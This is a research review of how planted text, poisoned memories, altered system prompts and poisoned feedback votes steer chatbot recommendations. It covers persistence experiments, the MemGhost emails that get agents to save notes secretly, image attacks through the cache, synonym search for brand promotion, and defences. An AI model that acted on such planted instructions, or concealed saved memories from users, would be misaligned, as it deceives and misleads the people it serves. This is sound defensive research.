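The leading developers now publish very low success rates for prompt injection. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 99.79% of indirect ones, up from 96.23% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI trained an automated attacker to generate the attacks. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that indirect attacks succeeded between 2.94% and 3.77% of the time against three versions of GPT-5.6. It notes that these rates describe OpenAI's tests, not the chance of a breach in ordinary use.

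Anthropic's results depend heavily on whether the test includes safeguards. Attempts to hijack Claude Opus 4.8 in a browser succeeded 31.5% of the time without extra safeguards and 0.5% of the time with them, according to the model's May 2026 system card, which VentureBeat covered in *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. People using the model through another company's product may not have the same safeguards. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that its next model, Mythos 5, had the best result so far on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on a later system card, notes further improvement against indirect injection.

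Independent tests of older models found much higher rates. In *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2026) counted how often AI agents clicked a planted button or link while working on copies of six popular websites. Rates averaged 25% and ranged from 13% for GPT-5 to 43% for DeepSeek-R1. Text that referred to the user's task was up to nearly six times as effective as generic text. The developers' figures are probably lower because the models they tested were better and the attacks were different.

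Even a very low success rate can produce many successful injections if many people's assistants read the same page. At a rate of 0.21%, a million readings would produce 2,100 successes. OpenAI's automated attacker was presumably better at writing injections than a shop owner who writes a few sentences, so ordinary injections of the same kind should succeed less often.

However, these tests mostly check whether an agent does something the user didn't ask for, so a biased recommendation may not count as a failure. In an example from Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems*, an agent reads an email with planted instructions. The attack succeeds if the agent discloses sensitive information, and fails if it summarises the email as the user asked. A summary that favoured the sender's product without leaking anything would not count as a successful attack.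 OpenAI has also retired an older test that covered search, because recent models scored almost perfectly on it. A model could therefore do extremely well on the published tests and still favour a product because its page claims high sales, as the four models in the shopping study did.

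## How long an instruction lasts within a conversation

Most tests of whether a model follows planted text check only its first answer after reading the text, but several studies from 2026 measure how long the effect lasts within a conversation. In these studies, the researchers put the text into the model's input themselves and nobody made a purchase, so the results don't show whether an attacker could get the text to the model or how it would affect people.

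### Why planted text can keep working

Because the application resends the earlier conversation with each new question, a slanted answer can shape later ones even after the page that caused it is no longer in the input. *IHDec* (Liu, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes a setup in which the history holds earlier questions and answers, but the input includes retrieved documents only for the current question. If Priya's assistant praised the Tarn grinder at turn 1, the input at turn 2 would still include that praise but not the blog post. By turn 6, when she asks which grinder to buy, the input may contain several of the model's own statements praising the Tarn. Something like this may explain why ChatGPT preferred Xiangyu's Shoes to Nike in the 2025 demonstration.

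Repetition could also give a planted claim more authority. Liu and colleagues use a ranking that places the assistant's replies below the user's messages but above outside data such as web pages, so the claim moves up one rank once the model repeats it in a reply.

Models also tend to continue patterns in a conversation. Liu and colleagues tested this with formatting rules, in conversations where the user contradicted the system prompt. A version of Llama-3.1-8B specially trained in whom to obey scored 26.8% for following the system prompt when the conflict came in a single turn, but only 12.6% over several turns. The researchers largely attribute the drop to the conversation history, which by then contained replies in the user's preferred format. The ordinary version of Llama-3.1-8B instead improved, from 15.1% in a single turn to 31.2% over several, and a Qwen model with a different kind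 of training also did slightly better in longer conversations.

### What weakens it

Researchers often attribute an instruction's weakening influence to its growing distance from the newest text. To produce each new token, a model calculates how much weight to give every earlier one, a process called attention. As the conversation grows, an old instruction shares that weight with more and more text. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews research on this, including work from 2024 in which Li and colleagues found significant drift from instructions within eight rounds. They hypothesized that fading attention was a cause.

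Later messages can also weaken the instruction. *Drift No More?* (2025) gave models a fixed set of constraints, then made stylistic requests that conflicted with them. In one four-turn example, Llama-3.1-8B broke its word limit on the second and third turns but complied again after a reminder on the fourth. GPT-4.1 kept to the constraints throughout. In Priya's case, a request for the cheapest grinder would conflict with the planted text, but a second page that praised the Tarn would act as a reminder.

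If the application deletes the oldest turns to save space, it will delete the post before the model's most recent praise of the Tarn. A summary might leave out the hidden request but still record that the assistant had recommended the Tarn, which would be enough to influence the next answer.

### A ten-turn test

*Persistent Semantic Entities in Tool-Augmented LLM Systems* (Wang, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on persistence. Wang uses "persistent semantic entities" to mean hidden state that keeps affecting an AI agent, such as a tool name that now points to a malicious function. In one experiment, conducted within a single conversation, Wang injected text into Llama-3.1-8B, added distracting turns, and asked a question at intervals up to turn 10 to test whether the text still had an effect. A separate model judged the answers.

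Wang tried four types of text. Examples include a preference for recommending Python over other programming languages, an instruction to include a certain phrase, a sign-off style, and the false claim that the capital of France is Lyon. The table shows how many of ten trials reflected the injected text.

| Injected text | At turn 0 | At turn 10 | 95% interval at turn 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference | 10 | 10 | 72–100% |
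| Instruction | 10 | 10 | 72–100% |
| Style of signing off | 9 | 1 | 2–40% |
| False fact | 0 | 0 | 0–28% |

The preference, the closest of the four to a product promotion, lasted all ten turns with no sign of weakening, and so did the instruction. The style had almost disappeared by turn 10. The model rejected the false fact every time and gave the correct capital.

Chatbots often recommend Python anyway, so the preference result might only reflect the model's usual recommendations. Wang doesn't give turn-by-turn results for clean conversations, but a separate experiment using the same set of examples included runs without injected text. The judge found no contamination in any of Llama's answers in those runs. This makes that explanation less likely, although a clean comparison at turn 10 would be better evidence.

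The scoring method can also affect the results. Wang first searched replies for keywords, which produced false alarms because a reply that the capital is Paris, not Lyon, still contains the word "Lyon". On false facts, this method had a false-positive rate of 83% when checked against the judge. The two methods agreed more than 95% of the time on the other three types, so the preference result doesn't depend much on which one Wang used. However, the paper's broadest claim is that 20 models adopted injected text between 20% and 100% of the time, and it relies on keywords and a measure of similar wording, so some of those apparent adoptions were probably corrections.

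### How much ten out of ten proves

Ten successes in ten trials don't prove that the true rate is 100%. The intervals in the table use Wilson's method, which copes better than simpler formulas with results near 0% or 100%. If p is the observed success rate, n is the number of trials and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval, the two ends are:

[p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)] / (1 + z²/n)

When every trial succeeds, p is 1 and the first term under the square root is zero. The root then equals z/2n, so the whole term after the ± sign equals z²/2n. For the lower end we subtract it, which cancels the z²/2n already in the formula and leaves:

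lower end = 1 / (1 + z²/n) = n / (n + z²)

With ten successes in ten trials, the lower end of the 95% Wilson interval is 10/(10 + 1.96²) = 10/13.84, or about 0.72. The injected preference might fail more than a quarter of the time in the long run and still have produced Wang's result. Raising the lower end to 0.95 would take 73 successes in a row.

The fall in the style result is too large to be chance, because the interval for nine out of ten (60% to 98%) doesn't overlap with the interval for one out of ten.

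The formula also assumes that the trials are independent. Wang set the model to always produce its most likely output, so the trials differed only in details such as the phrasing of the question and the content of the distracting turns. If these versions were very similar, ten of them would provide less information than ten independent trials, and the true lower end would be below 72%.

### Twenty turns on three other models

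Wang also ran a longer test on GPT-4o-mini and two sizes of Qwen2.5-coder, a programming model. Each figure is the number of trials out of five, first at turn 0 and then at turn 20. The two Qwen models gave identical results.

| Injected text | Each Qwen2.5-coder model | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Preference | 5 → 5 | 5 → 5 |
| Instruction | 0 → 0 | 0 → 5 |
| Style or persona | 5 → 0 | 3 → 5 |
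| False fact | 0 → 5 | 0 → 0 |

Only the preference lasted on every model. With five trials, the lower end of the Wilson interval is just 57%, but the same result on three models, plus Llama, is more convincing than a result on any one of them.

Whether the other types lasted depended on the model. The false fact persisted in both Qwen models, so we can't assume that models will correct false claims as a conversation goes on. The style disappeared on Qwen, as it had on Llama, but became more common on GPT-4o-mini.

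Some of the text also took effect late. Both Qwen models rejected the false fact at turn 0 but accepted it by turn 20, and GPT-4o-mini did the same with the instruction. Khodayari and colleagues' test of page summaries covered only the first answer, so it could not have detected a delayed effect like these.

### Why a preference might outlast a style

Wang suggests that a preference persists because no established fact contradicts it. Llama learned in training that Paris is the capital of France, which contradicts a claim that it is Lyon, but it learned no comparable fact that would contradict a rule about which programming language to recommend. The same would apply to a claim that the Tarn is the best grinder for most people.

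This explanation is plausible but incomplete. A way of signing off isn't true or false either, yet it faded on three of the four models. The Qwen models could presumably have checked the false fact against their training, but they eventually treated it as true. Wang describes correcting false facts as a tendency of particular models and suggests that changes of topic weaken a surface style more easily.

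Another possible reason is that a preference matters only when a relevant subject comes up. A reply about the weather, for example, doesn't contradict a preference for Python. But a sign-off has to appear in every reply, so each time the model leaves it out, the conversation history gains an example of a reply without it. If this is right, an instruction to recommend a product when someone asks for one should last longer than an instruction to mention the product in every answer. Wang's experiment wasn't designed to test this.

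### Where the injected text was

The meaning of these results depends heavily on where the text was injected. Wang describes three injection methods, and the one for false facts and preferences puts them at the front of the system prompt. The appendix on persistence specifies only that the injection happened at turn 0, so the preference may well have been in the system prompt for the whole conversation.

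If it was, the instruction's survival is much less surprising, and the result applies to an operator like the maker of the SmartShoes adviser rather than to an outsider. A sentence on a web page has less authority to begin with and may no longer be in the input after one answer.

Another limitation is that all four models are small or cheap and lag far behind the chatbots most people use in late 2026. Two of them, Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4o-mini, date from 2024. Newer models resist open commands better, but they may still keep a preference they have already adopted. Wang also warns against extending the results beyond the turns tested or to other model families.

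### Asking a fresh model to check the answer

If a conversation is contaminated, one remedy is to have the model check its answer outside that conversation. Wang compared this with asking the model to check its answer within the same conversation.

Checking in place was unreliable. GPT-4o-mini gave contaminated answers 75% of the time with or without the check. The rate fell from 100% to 55% on Gemini 2.0 Flash and from 100% to 80% on Claude 3.5 Haiku, but rose from 70% to 80% on Claude Sonnet 4. With 20 trials per condition, that rise is only two extra contaminated answers, which is weak evidence that the check did harm. The injected text was still in the context while the model judged its own work, which would explain a lack of benefit.

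In the other method, the model answers as usual, and then a separate call that doesn't include the contaminated conversation checks the facts in the answer. Wang tried this on eight models, again with 20 trials for each condition. Contaminated answers fell for every model, by between 20% and 79%, with a median of 36.5%. Across all eight models, they fell from 86 out of 160 to 50. The largest percentage drop was on Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, from 14 out of 20 to 3.

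The two methods can't be compared precisely because they were tested in different experiments, with only GPT-4o-mini in both. The evidence is also weaker than the number of trials suggests. In the main test of seven conditions on GPT-4o-mini, Wang ran 25 trials of each of four examples. Six of the seven contamination rates were exactly 25%, 50% or 75%, as we would expect if each example either always worked or never did. In that case, 100 trials would provide little more information than four.

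According to Wang, a fresh check also works less well on preferences than on false facts, for the same reason that preferences persist. A fact-checker can find that Lyon isn't the capital of France, but "I'd go for the Tarn" contains no false statement. A check against trusted reference answers or a different model did much better, leaving contamination in at most 10% of trials on seven of the eight models. Shopping questions, though, rarely have a trusted answer to compare with. It might work better to ask the clean model the shopper's question from scratch and see whether it also picks the Tarn.

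### Evidence that instructions fade

Other research shows an instruction fading almost immediately. In *DIAL* (2026), a study of ways to control how strongly a model follows instructions, the researchers told the model Gemma-2-9B in the first user message to express a certain concept, such as Shakespeare. They then made nine more requests without repeating the instruction. Two other models scored how strongly each answer expressed the concept, from 0 to 2. The average score fell from 1.44 in the first answer to 0.64 in the second and 0.20 in the tenth, close to the 0.16 measured with no instruction.

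When the researchers repeated the instruction in every message, the tenth answer still scored 1.27, so the length of the conversation didn't stop the model from following it. Planted text would be repeated in a similar way if a search returned the same page for each new question.

*DIAL* attributes the fading to attention that weakens as the conversation grows. But about two-thirds of the drop came between the first and second answers, when the conversation was still short. The model may have taken the instruction to apply only to the first request. Chang and colleagues' shoe prompt told the model to remember its rules in any situation, which might prevent that interpretation.

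Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *CONTEXTECHO*, studied much longer conversations. They collected 57 real sessions with AI coding assistants, the longest with 2,484 user turns. At various points in a session, they copied it, asked the copy a personal question, such as what its favourite programming language was, and then discarded the copy. This let them question the model repeatedly without changing the original session. As a control, they asked the same questions after meaningless filler of the same length.

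In a fresh chat, a model would typically say it has no preferences, but after a long coding session it might name Python. On one session of 1,242 turns, 17 of 23 models shifted at least 0.3 points away from their usual reserved manner on a 0-to-3 scale, compared with the filler. A later extension to newer models found a shift of 1.2 points in Claude Opus 5 and almost none in GPT-6. The size of the effect is uncertain because the five models that judged answers from the full set of sessions disagreed even about the direction of the average shift.

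The manner that faded came from the models' training, so the study didn't test how long an injection lasts. But the results give reason to doubt that instructions simply wear off with distance. The shift was already present at the earliest points measured and did not grow steadily, and the comparison with filler means that length alone can't explain it. Summarising didn't reliably undo the shift either, with an average change of only 0.03 points across the 169 times the coding assistant condensed its history. An application that summarises old turns may therefore keep some of their influence, though Ding and colleagues didn't test this with planted text.

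They also found that a reminder of about 78 tokens, inserted once, restored the usual manner in nearly all the models. The effect did not measurably fade over the periods they tested. A few sentences can therefore change a model's behavior even after thousands of steps of other work. But the reminder consisted of user messages, each followed by a scripted reply in which the assistant agreed, and a web page can't normally insert either.

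The fading in *DIAL* doesn't necessarily contradict Wang's result. The concept in *DIAL* had to appear in every answer, which makes it more like Wang's sign-off than the preference for Python. Wang's preference may also have been in the system prompt, while the concept was in an old user message. A hidden request to recommend the Tarn also asks for a preference, but if it comes from a web page, it has a weaker position than an instruction in a system prompt or user message. I expect it to last longer than a style instruction from the same page, but no one has measured this on a current chatbot.

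### Images that outlast their own removal

Attackers with more resources can make an influence last even after the application removes its source. *Visual Memory Attacks Can Persist Through The KV-Cache* (Dobre, Schwinn and colleagues, 2026) describes such an attack, which made tiny changes to the pixels of ordinary photographs. The changes were designed to make the model Qwen3-VL-8B chat normally until someone asked which stock to buy, and then recommend GameStop.

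An earlier version of this attack worked only while the model had access to the image. When the researchers blocked that access just before the question about stocks, the attack never succeeded. They then trained new images to work even after the model lost access to them. These succeeded about 80% to 90% of the time when the target was a stock or a political party, and 40% to 60% when it was a car or a phone.

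The influence survived in the model's cache, which stores intermediate calculations so that the model doesn't have to process the whole conversation again. The model had made some of these calculations while the image was visible. When the researchers kept the same conversation but swapped in a cache from the unaltered image, the attack failed. An application that recalculated everything from the remaining text should therefore remove the influence.

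To make such an image, an attacker needs full access to the model's internals and has to run a long computer search, so this isn't a lightweight injection that a shop owner with a blog could carry out. Planting a sentence takes much less effort, and its claim can stay in the conversation after the sentence is removed if the model has repeated it in an answer. Recalculating the cache would not remove the repeated claim.

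## How an instruction carries over to later conversations

When Priya closes the session in which she asked about descaling, the assistant loses access to the blog post and its own praise of the Tarn. If she asks about grinders in a new session a week later, the planted request can affect the answer only if the assistant saved something from it. In May 2024, OpenAI gave ChatGPT a memory that lasts between conversations. *Trust No AI*, published the same year, shows that websites, documents and images could make ChatGPT save an outsider's instructions to that memory. In the paper's demonstration, the saved instructions made ChatGPT quietly send the user's later conversations to an attacker.

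### The life of a saved memory

In ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, the model saves memories itself by calling a memory tool, according to *Hidden in Memory* (Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues, 2026). In other systems, a separate program such as Mem0 reads the conversation and decides what to keep. It often does this in the background, after the planted text has entered the conversation.

Some systems save text word for word, while others extract facts or write a summary. Extracting or summarizing can remove a planted request, but it can also preserve the request and remove any sign of its source. A blog post's request to recommend the Tarn might become a note that Priya prefers Tarn grinders. Pulipaka and colleagues describe a similar case where a marketing page leads an assistant to record that the user prefers a certain brand of drinks.

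A saved note has no effect until the application loads it into the model's input. The application loads notes in a core file every time, but it loads notes in a database only when a search finds them similar to the new question. In *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (2026), Zhang, Zhao and colleagues trained a model to write attack emails. During training, they gave a note in searchable storage a fifth of the credit they gave one in a core file, because the application might never load it.

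Once the note is in the input, the model has little basis for rejecting it. The application puts it in the system prompt or before the user's question, alongside genuine facts about the user, and often nothing in the note shows that a stranger wrote it. Personalisation also depends on the model following such notes. But the way a system presents its memories matters. Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) tested five memory systems in *When Agents Remember Too Much* and found that planted notes had the least effect on ExpeL, which treats memories as examples of past attempts rather than as facts.

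The chance that planted text affects an answer in a later session is therefore a product of its own:

P(later answer affected) = P(saved) × P(loaded, given saved) × P(acted on, given loaded)

### "Summarize with AI" buttons

Companies are already trying to plant notes like these. *Manipulating AI memory for profit*, a February 2026 report by Microsoft, describes websites with a "Summarize with AI" button that links to an assistant such as Copilot, ChatGPT or Claude. The link's address contains a prompt that asks the assistant to summarize the page and then to remember the company as a trusted source. When a visitor clicks the button, the assistant opens with the prompt already in the input box and, according to Microsoft, runs it automatically.

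The application sends all this text as the user's own message, so the assistant gives the company's words the same authority as the user's, as it would with a copied snippet. The request to remember something also looks normal, because users often make such requests. Visitors can see the text if they hover over the button or read the message after it opens, but many people who want a quick summary presumably do neither.

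Microsoft's researchers looked at links to AI assistants in 60 days of email traffic and found 50 different prompts of this kind from 31 companies, in more than a dozen industries that included finance, health and legal services. All the companies were legitimate businesses, and one sold security products. Most of the published examples were instructions to treat the company as an authority or a source to cite, and the most aggressive prompts added marketing copy about a product's features. Companies need no skill to do this, because free tools such as CiteMET provide ready-made code for the buttons.

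These figures count attempts. Microsoft found 50 different prompts but doesn't say how many people clicked on them or how many assistants saved the note. Success varied by assistant and over time, and in several cases Microsoft could no longer reproduce behaviour that people had reported in Copilot. But the sample includes only buttons that someone sent by email, so many more than 31 companies could be doing this.

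The report's stories of harm are hypothetical. In one, an executive commits millions to a cloud provider because of a button clicked weeks earlier, and in another, a small business loses its reserves in cryptocurrency. Microsoft says the executive's story "isn't a thought experiment", but it gives evidence only that companies planted recommendations, not that anyone followed one. The researchers also don't report whether a note that a company is a trusted source changes what an assistant recommends. It might only make the assistant cite the company's blog more often, which would have some value to the company but might not lead to sales.

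### Saving a note and acting on it

Several experiments from 2026 measured how often AI agents save planted text and how often they act on it in later sessions. The experiments did not measure the effect on people's choices, because nobody in them bought anything.

Two of the attacks arrive in the user's inbox. In *MemGhost*, Zhang and colleagues put one malicious email among harmless ones on a real mail server, let a personal agent such as OpenClaw process the inbox, and asked a related question in a new session. In *GhostWriter*, Torres and colleagues used emails and calendar invitations in 16 scenarios and tested each of the five memory systems with four models. In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) instead planted text once in something the agent had looked up with a tool, then followed the agent through a series of ordinary tasks.

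In *MEMORY Wins All*, a 2027 conference paper, Seo, Choi and colleagues used opinionated social media comments together with a rigged add-on that the user had to install. In *MemForm* (2026), Pan, Shao and colleagues directly controlled what the agent's memory contained or was built from, so their study has no figure for how often an outsider's text gets saved.

| Study | Model or models | Planted text saved | Later answers or actions changed |
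|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | GPT-5.4, checking email in the background | 96.4% | 87.5% |
| Zhang and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6, same task | 73.2% | 71.4% |
| Torres and colleagues | Average of four models | About 98% | About 60% |
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Luna, with text not tuned to the memory system | 61–99% | 8–21% of later tasks |
| Seo and colleagues | GPT-5.5 | 95.5%, selected by the add-on | 91%, against 41.8% with a clean memory |
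| Pan and colleagues | Six models | Not measured | 35–84% (multiple choice), 49–87% (free-form) |

The figures in the last column measure different things. Zhang and colleagues and Torres and colleagues each asked a later question chosen to match the planted note. Yang and colleagues counted every later task, including many to which the note was barely relevant. By their broader measure, the agent acted on the note at least once in 15% to 46% of runs.

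MemoryDojo shows most clearly at which step a planted instruction fails. With the memory system A-MEM, the agent saved the planted text in 99% of runs. A-MEM loaded the text into the agent's input in 90% of later tasks, and the agent acted on it in 23% of those, or about 21% of all later tasks. Another system, Graphiti, saved the text just as often but loaded it in only 33% of later tasks. In one banking run, Graphiti had stored the text word for word, but the facts it returned from its database didn't include it.

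Ordinary memories also make planted text less likely to affect later tasks. When Yang and colleagues first filled the memory with about 50 everyday conversations, the agents saved planted text about as often as before. However, they acted on it in at most 5.3% of later tasks, and agents using a system called Letta never did. A person who has used an assistant for years may therefore be safer on any one question than a new user. But the risk adds up over many questions. With one system, 45% of the runs with a filled memory included at least one affected task.

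### Whether a few ordinary sentences are enough

Zhang and colleagues trained a model to write MemGhost's emails by rewarding it when a practice agent saved the note without mentioning it to the user. They also tried five handwritten emails that asked the agent to save the note and not tell the user. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 never saved the note from the handwritten emails. Grok 4.1 Fast, a cheaper model, saved it from the plainest one 87.5% of the time when checking email in the background.

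Yet Torres and colleagues' emails and most of the untuned text in MemoryDojo got into memory nearly every time, probably because those systems save a record of almost everything the agent does. OpenClaw lets the model choose what to save, and a well-trained model can refuse. Pulipaka and colleagues found similar differences between models when they hid a reusable instruction in documents. GPT-5.5 saved the false note in up to 99.8% of trials, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 saved only 15 of the 200 notes that were meant to change an agent's actions. An automated search wrote the instruction, so these figures don't show what a shop owner could achieve either.

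MemGhost's 87.5% rate also depends on how the researchers chose their cases. They began with 200 false memories, wrote each one directly into an agent's memory, and kept only the 108 that changed its behaviour. A company that planted a note without testing it first should expect a lower rate.

Polite requests and false claims seem to get past filters more easily than orders do. Torres and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 mini to look for prompt injections in their emails, and it flagged 85% of those that gave orders but only 6% of those that made polite requests or false claims. Both kinds of text could change an agent's behaviour once the agent had saved them. Similarly, in the shopping study, claims of high sales worked better than commands on most of the larger models.

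### Social media comments and a rigged add-on

*MEMORY Wins All* is the closest of these studies to product promotion. An agent summarised social media posts every day, and the attackers commented under popular posts, praising a brand or taking a side on a rumour or political question. The comments contained no instructions. The add-on that produced the summaries identified the attackers' comments by a hidden statistical pattern in their wording and saved them to the agent's memory, along with a list of the decisions they might affect. When comparing two brands, GPT-5.5 favoured the promoted one in 98% of answers, up from 39% with a clean memory.

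The comments had very little effect on DeepSeek-V4-Flash when Seo and colleagues removed the add-on's rigged selection and its special way of recording comments. The table shows the percentage of answers that agreed with the attackers.

| Topic | Clean memory | Comments, ordinary summary | Comments, rigged add-on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brands | 27 | 22 | 100 |
| Celebrity rumours | 45 | 6 | 99 |
| Political issues | 8 | 3 | 98 |
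| Public figures | 6.5 | 13 | 100 |

With an ordinary summary, the comments did better than a clean memory only for public figures. The clean-memory figures come from a separate experiment, so small differences may mean nothing. Still, there is no sign that posting comments is enough. The attackers also need people to install their add-on. That may not be very hard, because neither the eight security scanners the researchers tried nor the official store for OpenClaw add-ons flagged it.

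Saving the comments wasn't always enough to change the answers. When the add-on selected the attackers' comments but saved them in the ordinary way, agreement was 83% to 85% on three topics but only 14% on celebrity rumours.

Saved notes worked less often when they contradicted something the model already knew. Notes supporting well-known conspiracy theories produced the attackers' answer 28% of the time, and 63% when the researchers replaced the recognisable names with invented ones. This fits the results within a single conversation, where a preference lasted on every model but a false fact often didn't. The model would have no knowledge of a new brand like the Tarn for a note to contradict.

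### A slanted memory with no false notes

MemForm shows that a memory can mislead even when every experience in it is real. In one part of the study, Pan and colleagues gave the agent a fixed pool of real experiences and changed only which ones it kept. DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered 96.2% of questions appropriately with the full pool, but only 28.8% with the slanted selection. Changing the order in which the agent processed the same experiences also changed its answers.

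The researchers counted only questions that a model answered appropriately both without memory and with a clean memory. The rates in the table measure how easily memory can spoil a good answer, not how often attackers succeed, since an outsider would still need a way to control what the agent keeps. But if Priya's assistant had recorded only the times a Tarn product worked well, checking whether each note was true wouldn't reveal the problem.

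### Altered system prompts

A poisoned memory normally affects one user, but a change to an assistant's system prompt affects everyone who uses the assistant, starting with the next question, and the model doesn't have to save anything. In their May 2025 paper, Guo and Cai describe two ways an outsider could get a slanted prompt into an assistant. The outsider could break into an existing application, for instance through a flaw in its software or in a code library its developer uses. Or they could publish their own application with the prompt already in it and wait for people to install it, much like the maker of the SmartShoes adviser.

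Guo and Cai define the attack formally. Let s be the original system prompt, s′ the altered one, and f(s, x) the model's answer to the user's prompt x. The attack succeeds if there is a set of user prompts X such that:

f(s′, x) ≠ f(s, x) for every x in X

This condition is weak because X may contain a single prompt and the answers may differ in any way. A model that varies its wording slightly each time could meet it by chance. The definition therefore can't be used to measure how far an altered prompt pushes people towards a product, and the size of X matters more than whether the condition holds.

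In the paper's experiments, altered prompts worked without any trick to get around safety training, on tasks such as mathematics, coding and judging the mood of a sentence. The researchers also suggest that an altered prompt could insert phishing links into recommendations for a dental clinic. Getting access to the prompt is the difficult step, and the researchers assume that the attacker already has that access.

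### Votes that change the model for everyone

Some developers train their models on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes users give to answers. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) showed how one user could exploit this to plant a false claim in a model. The user asks the model to choose at random between a true statement and a false one, and votes for the false one whenever it appears. After the next round of training, the model is more likely to make the false claim to other people.

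The random choice makes the model write the false claim only some of the time. Users can vote only on what the model writes, so if it never made the claim, they could not vote for it. If it always did, training would have little left to change.

In the main experiment, the attacker supplied 200 of the 2,000 training examples, and the false claim was about an invented animal. Before training, the small open model Zephyr-7B chose the false statement in 5% of multiple-choice questions. Afterwards it did so in 51%, or 65% if the attacker had also included the question that other users would ask. But people rarely give a chatbot two statements to choose from, and when the researchers asked an open question about the animal, the model fell back on what it had learned before this training. Even when the attacker supplied 5,000 of 10,000 examples, the model repeated the false claim in only 16% of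 its answers.

The attack worked much better when it strengthened something the model could already do. With the smaller set of examples, the model wrote insecure code in 60% of open-ended programming tasks. If this holds for products, which Hillel and colleagues didn't test, votes might more easily make a model favour one well-known brand over another than make it recommend a brand that wasn't in its training data.

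A few malicious votes may sway a model even when honest votes far outnumber them. In a test with fake financial news, the model chose the false headline 73% of the time with 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones, compared with 34% with none. The test again used multiple-choice questions and a small model. The researchers didn't test commercial chatbots, whose developers may filter out suspicious votes.

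### Removing the influence

Closing a conversation doesn't remove any of these influences. An operator has to restore the original system prompt if it was altered, and a developer has to retrain a model that was trained on poisoned votes or go back to an earlier version. Saved memories are the only one of these that users can do much about themselves.

Microsoft advises people to look through their saved memories, delete any they don't remember creating, and clear the whole memory if they have clicked on a suspicious link. Microsoft 365 Copilot users can do this in the personalisation settings, where they can also turn memory off. Reviewing memories works best when the assistant shows them as a short list. Zhang and colleagues point out that some agents keep them in databases that people can't easily read. Even someone who finds a note calling a website a trusted source may not think it suspicious.

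Deleting the original note may also leave copies behind. An agent that acts on a planted instruction may save a record of what it did, and this record can contain the instruction. In MemoryDojo's runs with A-MEM, a later copy of this kind was present in about 40% of the cases where planted content came back into the input. Anyone cleaning up a memory would have to search for the brand or claim, not just delete the original note.

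Automatic expiry could help people who never check. These studies didn't test notes with an expiry date, but MemoryDojo suggests that one would be most useful for core notes, which Letta puts into every input. In runs of up to 60 sessions, planted text kept affecting about 15% of tasks with Letta, while with the four other systems its effect faded as other memories competed with it. However, core notes are also where an assistant is likely to keep facts that the user never wants it to forget, such as an allergy.

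Another approach is to have a model review each note before the agent saves it. Seo and colleagues' filter caught 82.1% of the planted comments and wrongly flagged 5.6% of ordinary notes. It caught only 69.3% of the planted comments about brands, presumably because an opinion about a product is normal to remember. Of the five defences that Pan and colleagues tried on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the best lowered the average rate of changed answers only from 58.8% to 50.6%.

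Torres and colleagues' defence, AM-Sentry, also considers where a note came from. In its middle setting, a model scores each note from 0 to 1 for usefulness, trustworthiness, type and origin. The program then calculates:

value = 0.6 × usefulness + 0.4 × trustworthiness

risk = type × (1 − origin)

The program saves the note only if the value is above 0.4 and the risk is below 0.6. An instruction has a type score of 1, a preference 0.5 and a fact 0. A statement by the user has an origin score of 1, an untrusted email 0.2 and an unknown source 0. An instruction in an untrusted email therefore has a risk of 1 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.8, and the program rejects it.

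A planted preference, by contrast, always passes the risk test, because its risk is only 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 even when the source is unknown. The program would reject a note that Priya prefers Tarn grinders only if the model rated it useless or untrustworthy.

AM-Sentry's strictest setting uses a longer checklist and has a second model check the first one's work. With this setting, agents saved only 15% of attack notes on average across three models, but still saved 77% on Llama 3.1 8B. When AM-Sentry also screened notes as the agent loaded them, attacks succeeded less than 12% of the time on the three stronger models and 20% of the time on Llama, with little loss in the agents' ordinary work. Torres and colleagues chose the weights by intuition and didn't test the defence against attackers who knew about it.

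A record of origin also has to be accurate, and pre-filled links make that difficult. The application receives the company's text as the user's own message, so AM-Sentry would give it an origin score of 1 and a risk of zero, even if it were an outright instruction. To prevent this, the application would have to record that the text came from a link and ask the user before saving anything from it.

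## What biased answers do to shopping choices

Two experiments measured how slanted chatbot answers affect people's choices. The first showed participants answers to slightly altered prompts, and the second had them use a chatbot instructed to sell to them. Neither experiment used text that an outsider had planted in a web page or file.

### Suggested prompts with a few words changed

Many prompts come from a supplier, such as a chatbot that suggests questions or a service that rewrites what the user typed. In *LLM Whisperer*, Lin, Gerchanovsky and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a supplier could promote a brand just by replacing a few words in the prompt with synonyms. The altered prompt still asks an ordinary shopping question and doesn't name the brand. It contains no hidden instruction, so it isn't prompt injection in the usual sense, and a filter that looks for planted commands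 wouldn't detect it.

The method works because models are sensitive to wording. The researchers asked six small open models for recommendations in 77 product categories, using several paraphrases of each question and collecting 1,000 answers to each paraphrase. One model never mentioned Instant Pot near the start of its answers to one question about pressure cookers, but always did when the question asked for slightly different features.

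To find useful synonyms, the researchers compiled a dictionary of 94 words and generated the versions of each question that it allowed. The number of versions grows quickly. A question with five replaceable words and four options for each has 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, and one of the actual questions had 6,144. Collecting answers to all of them would have taken too long, so the researchers calculated a score for each version x:

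loss(x) = −log P(the answer begins with a name for the target brand | x)

For Apple laptops, the names might be "Apple" and "MacBook". If a new word raises the probability from 5% to 50%, the loss falls from about 3.0 to 0.7. The version with the lowest loss is most likely to make the model name the brand immediately. This calculation requires the model's probabilities for each token, which the researchers could get only from open models. A supplier without these probabilities could try different versions and count the brand mentions.

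For brands that a model already mentioned in at most half of its answers, the new wording raised mentions by an average of only 0.43 to 2.05 percentage points, depending on the model, though the largest gain was 78.3 points.

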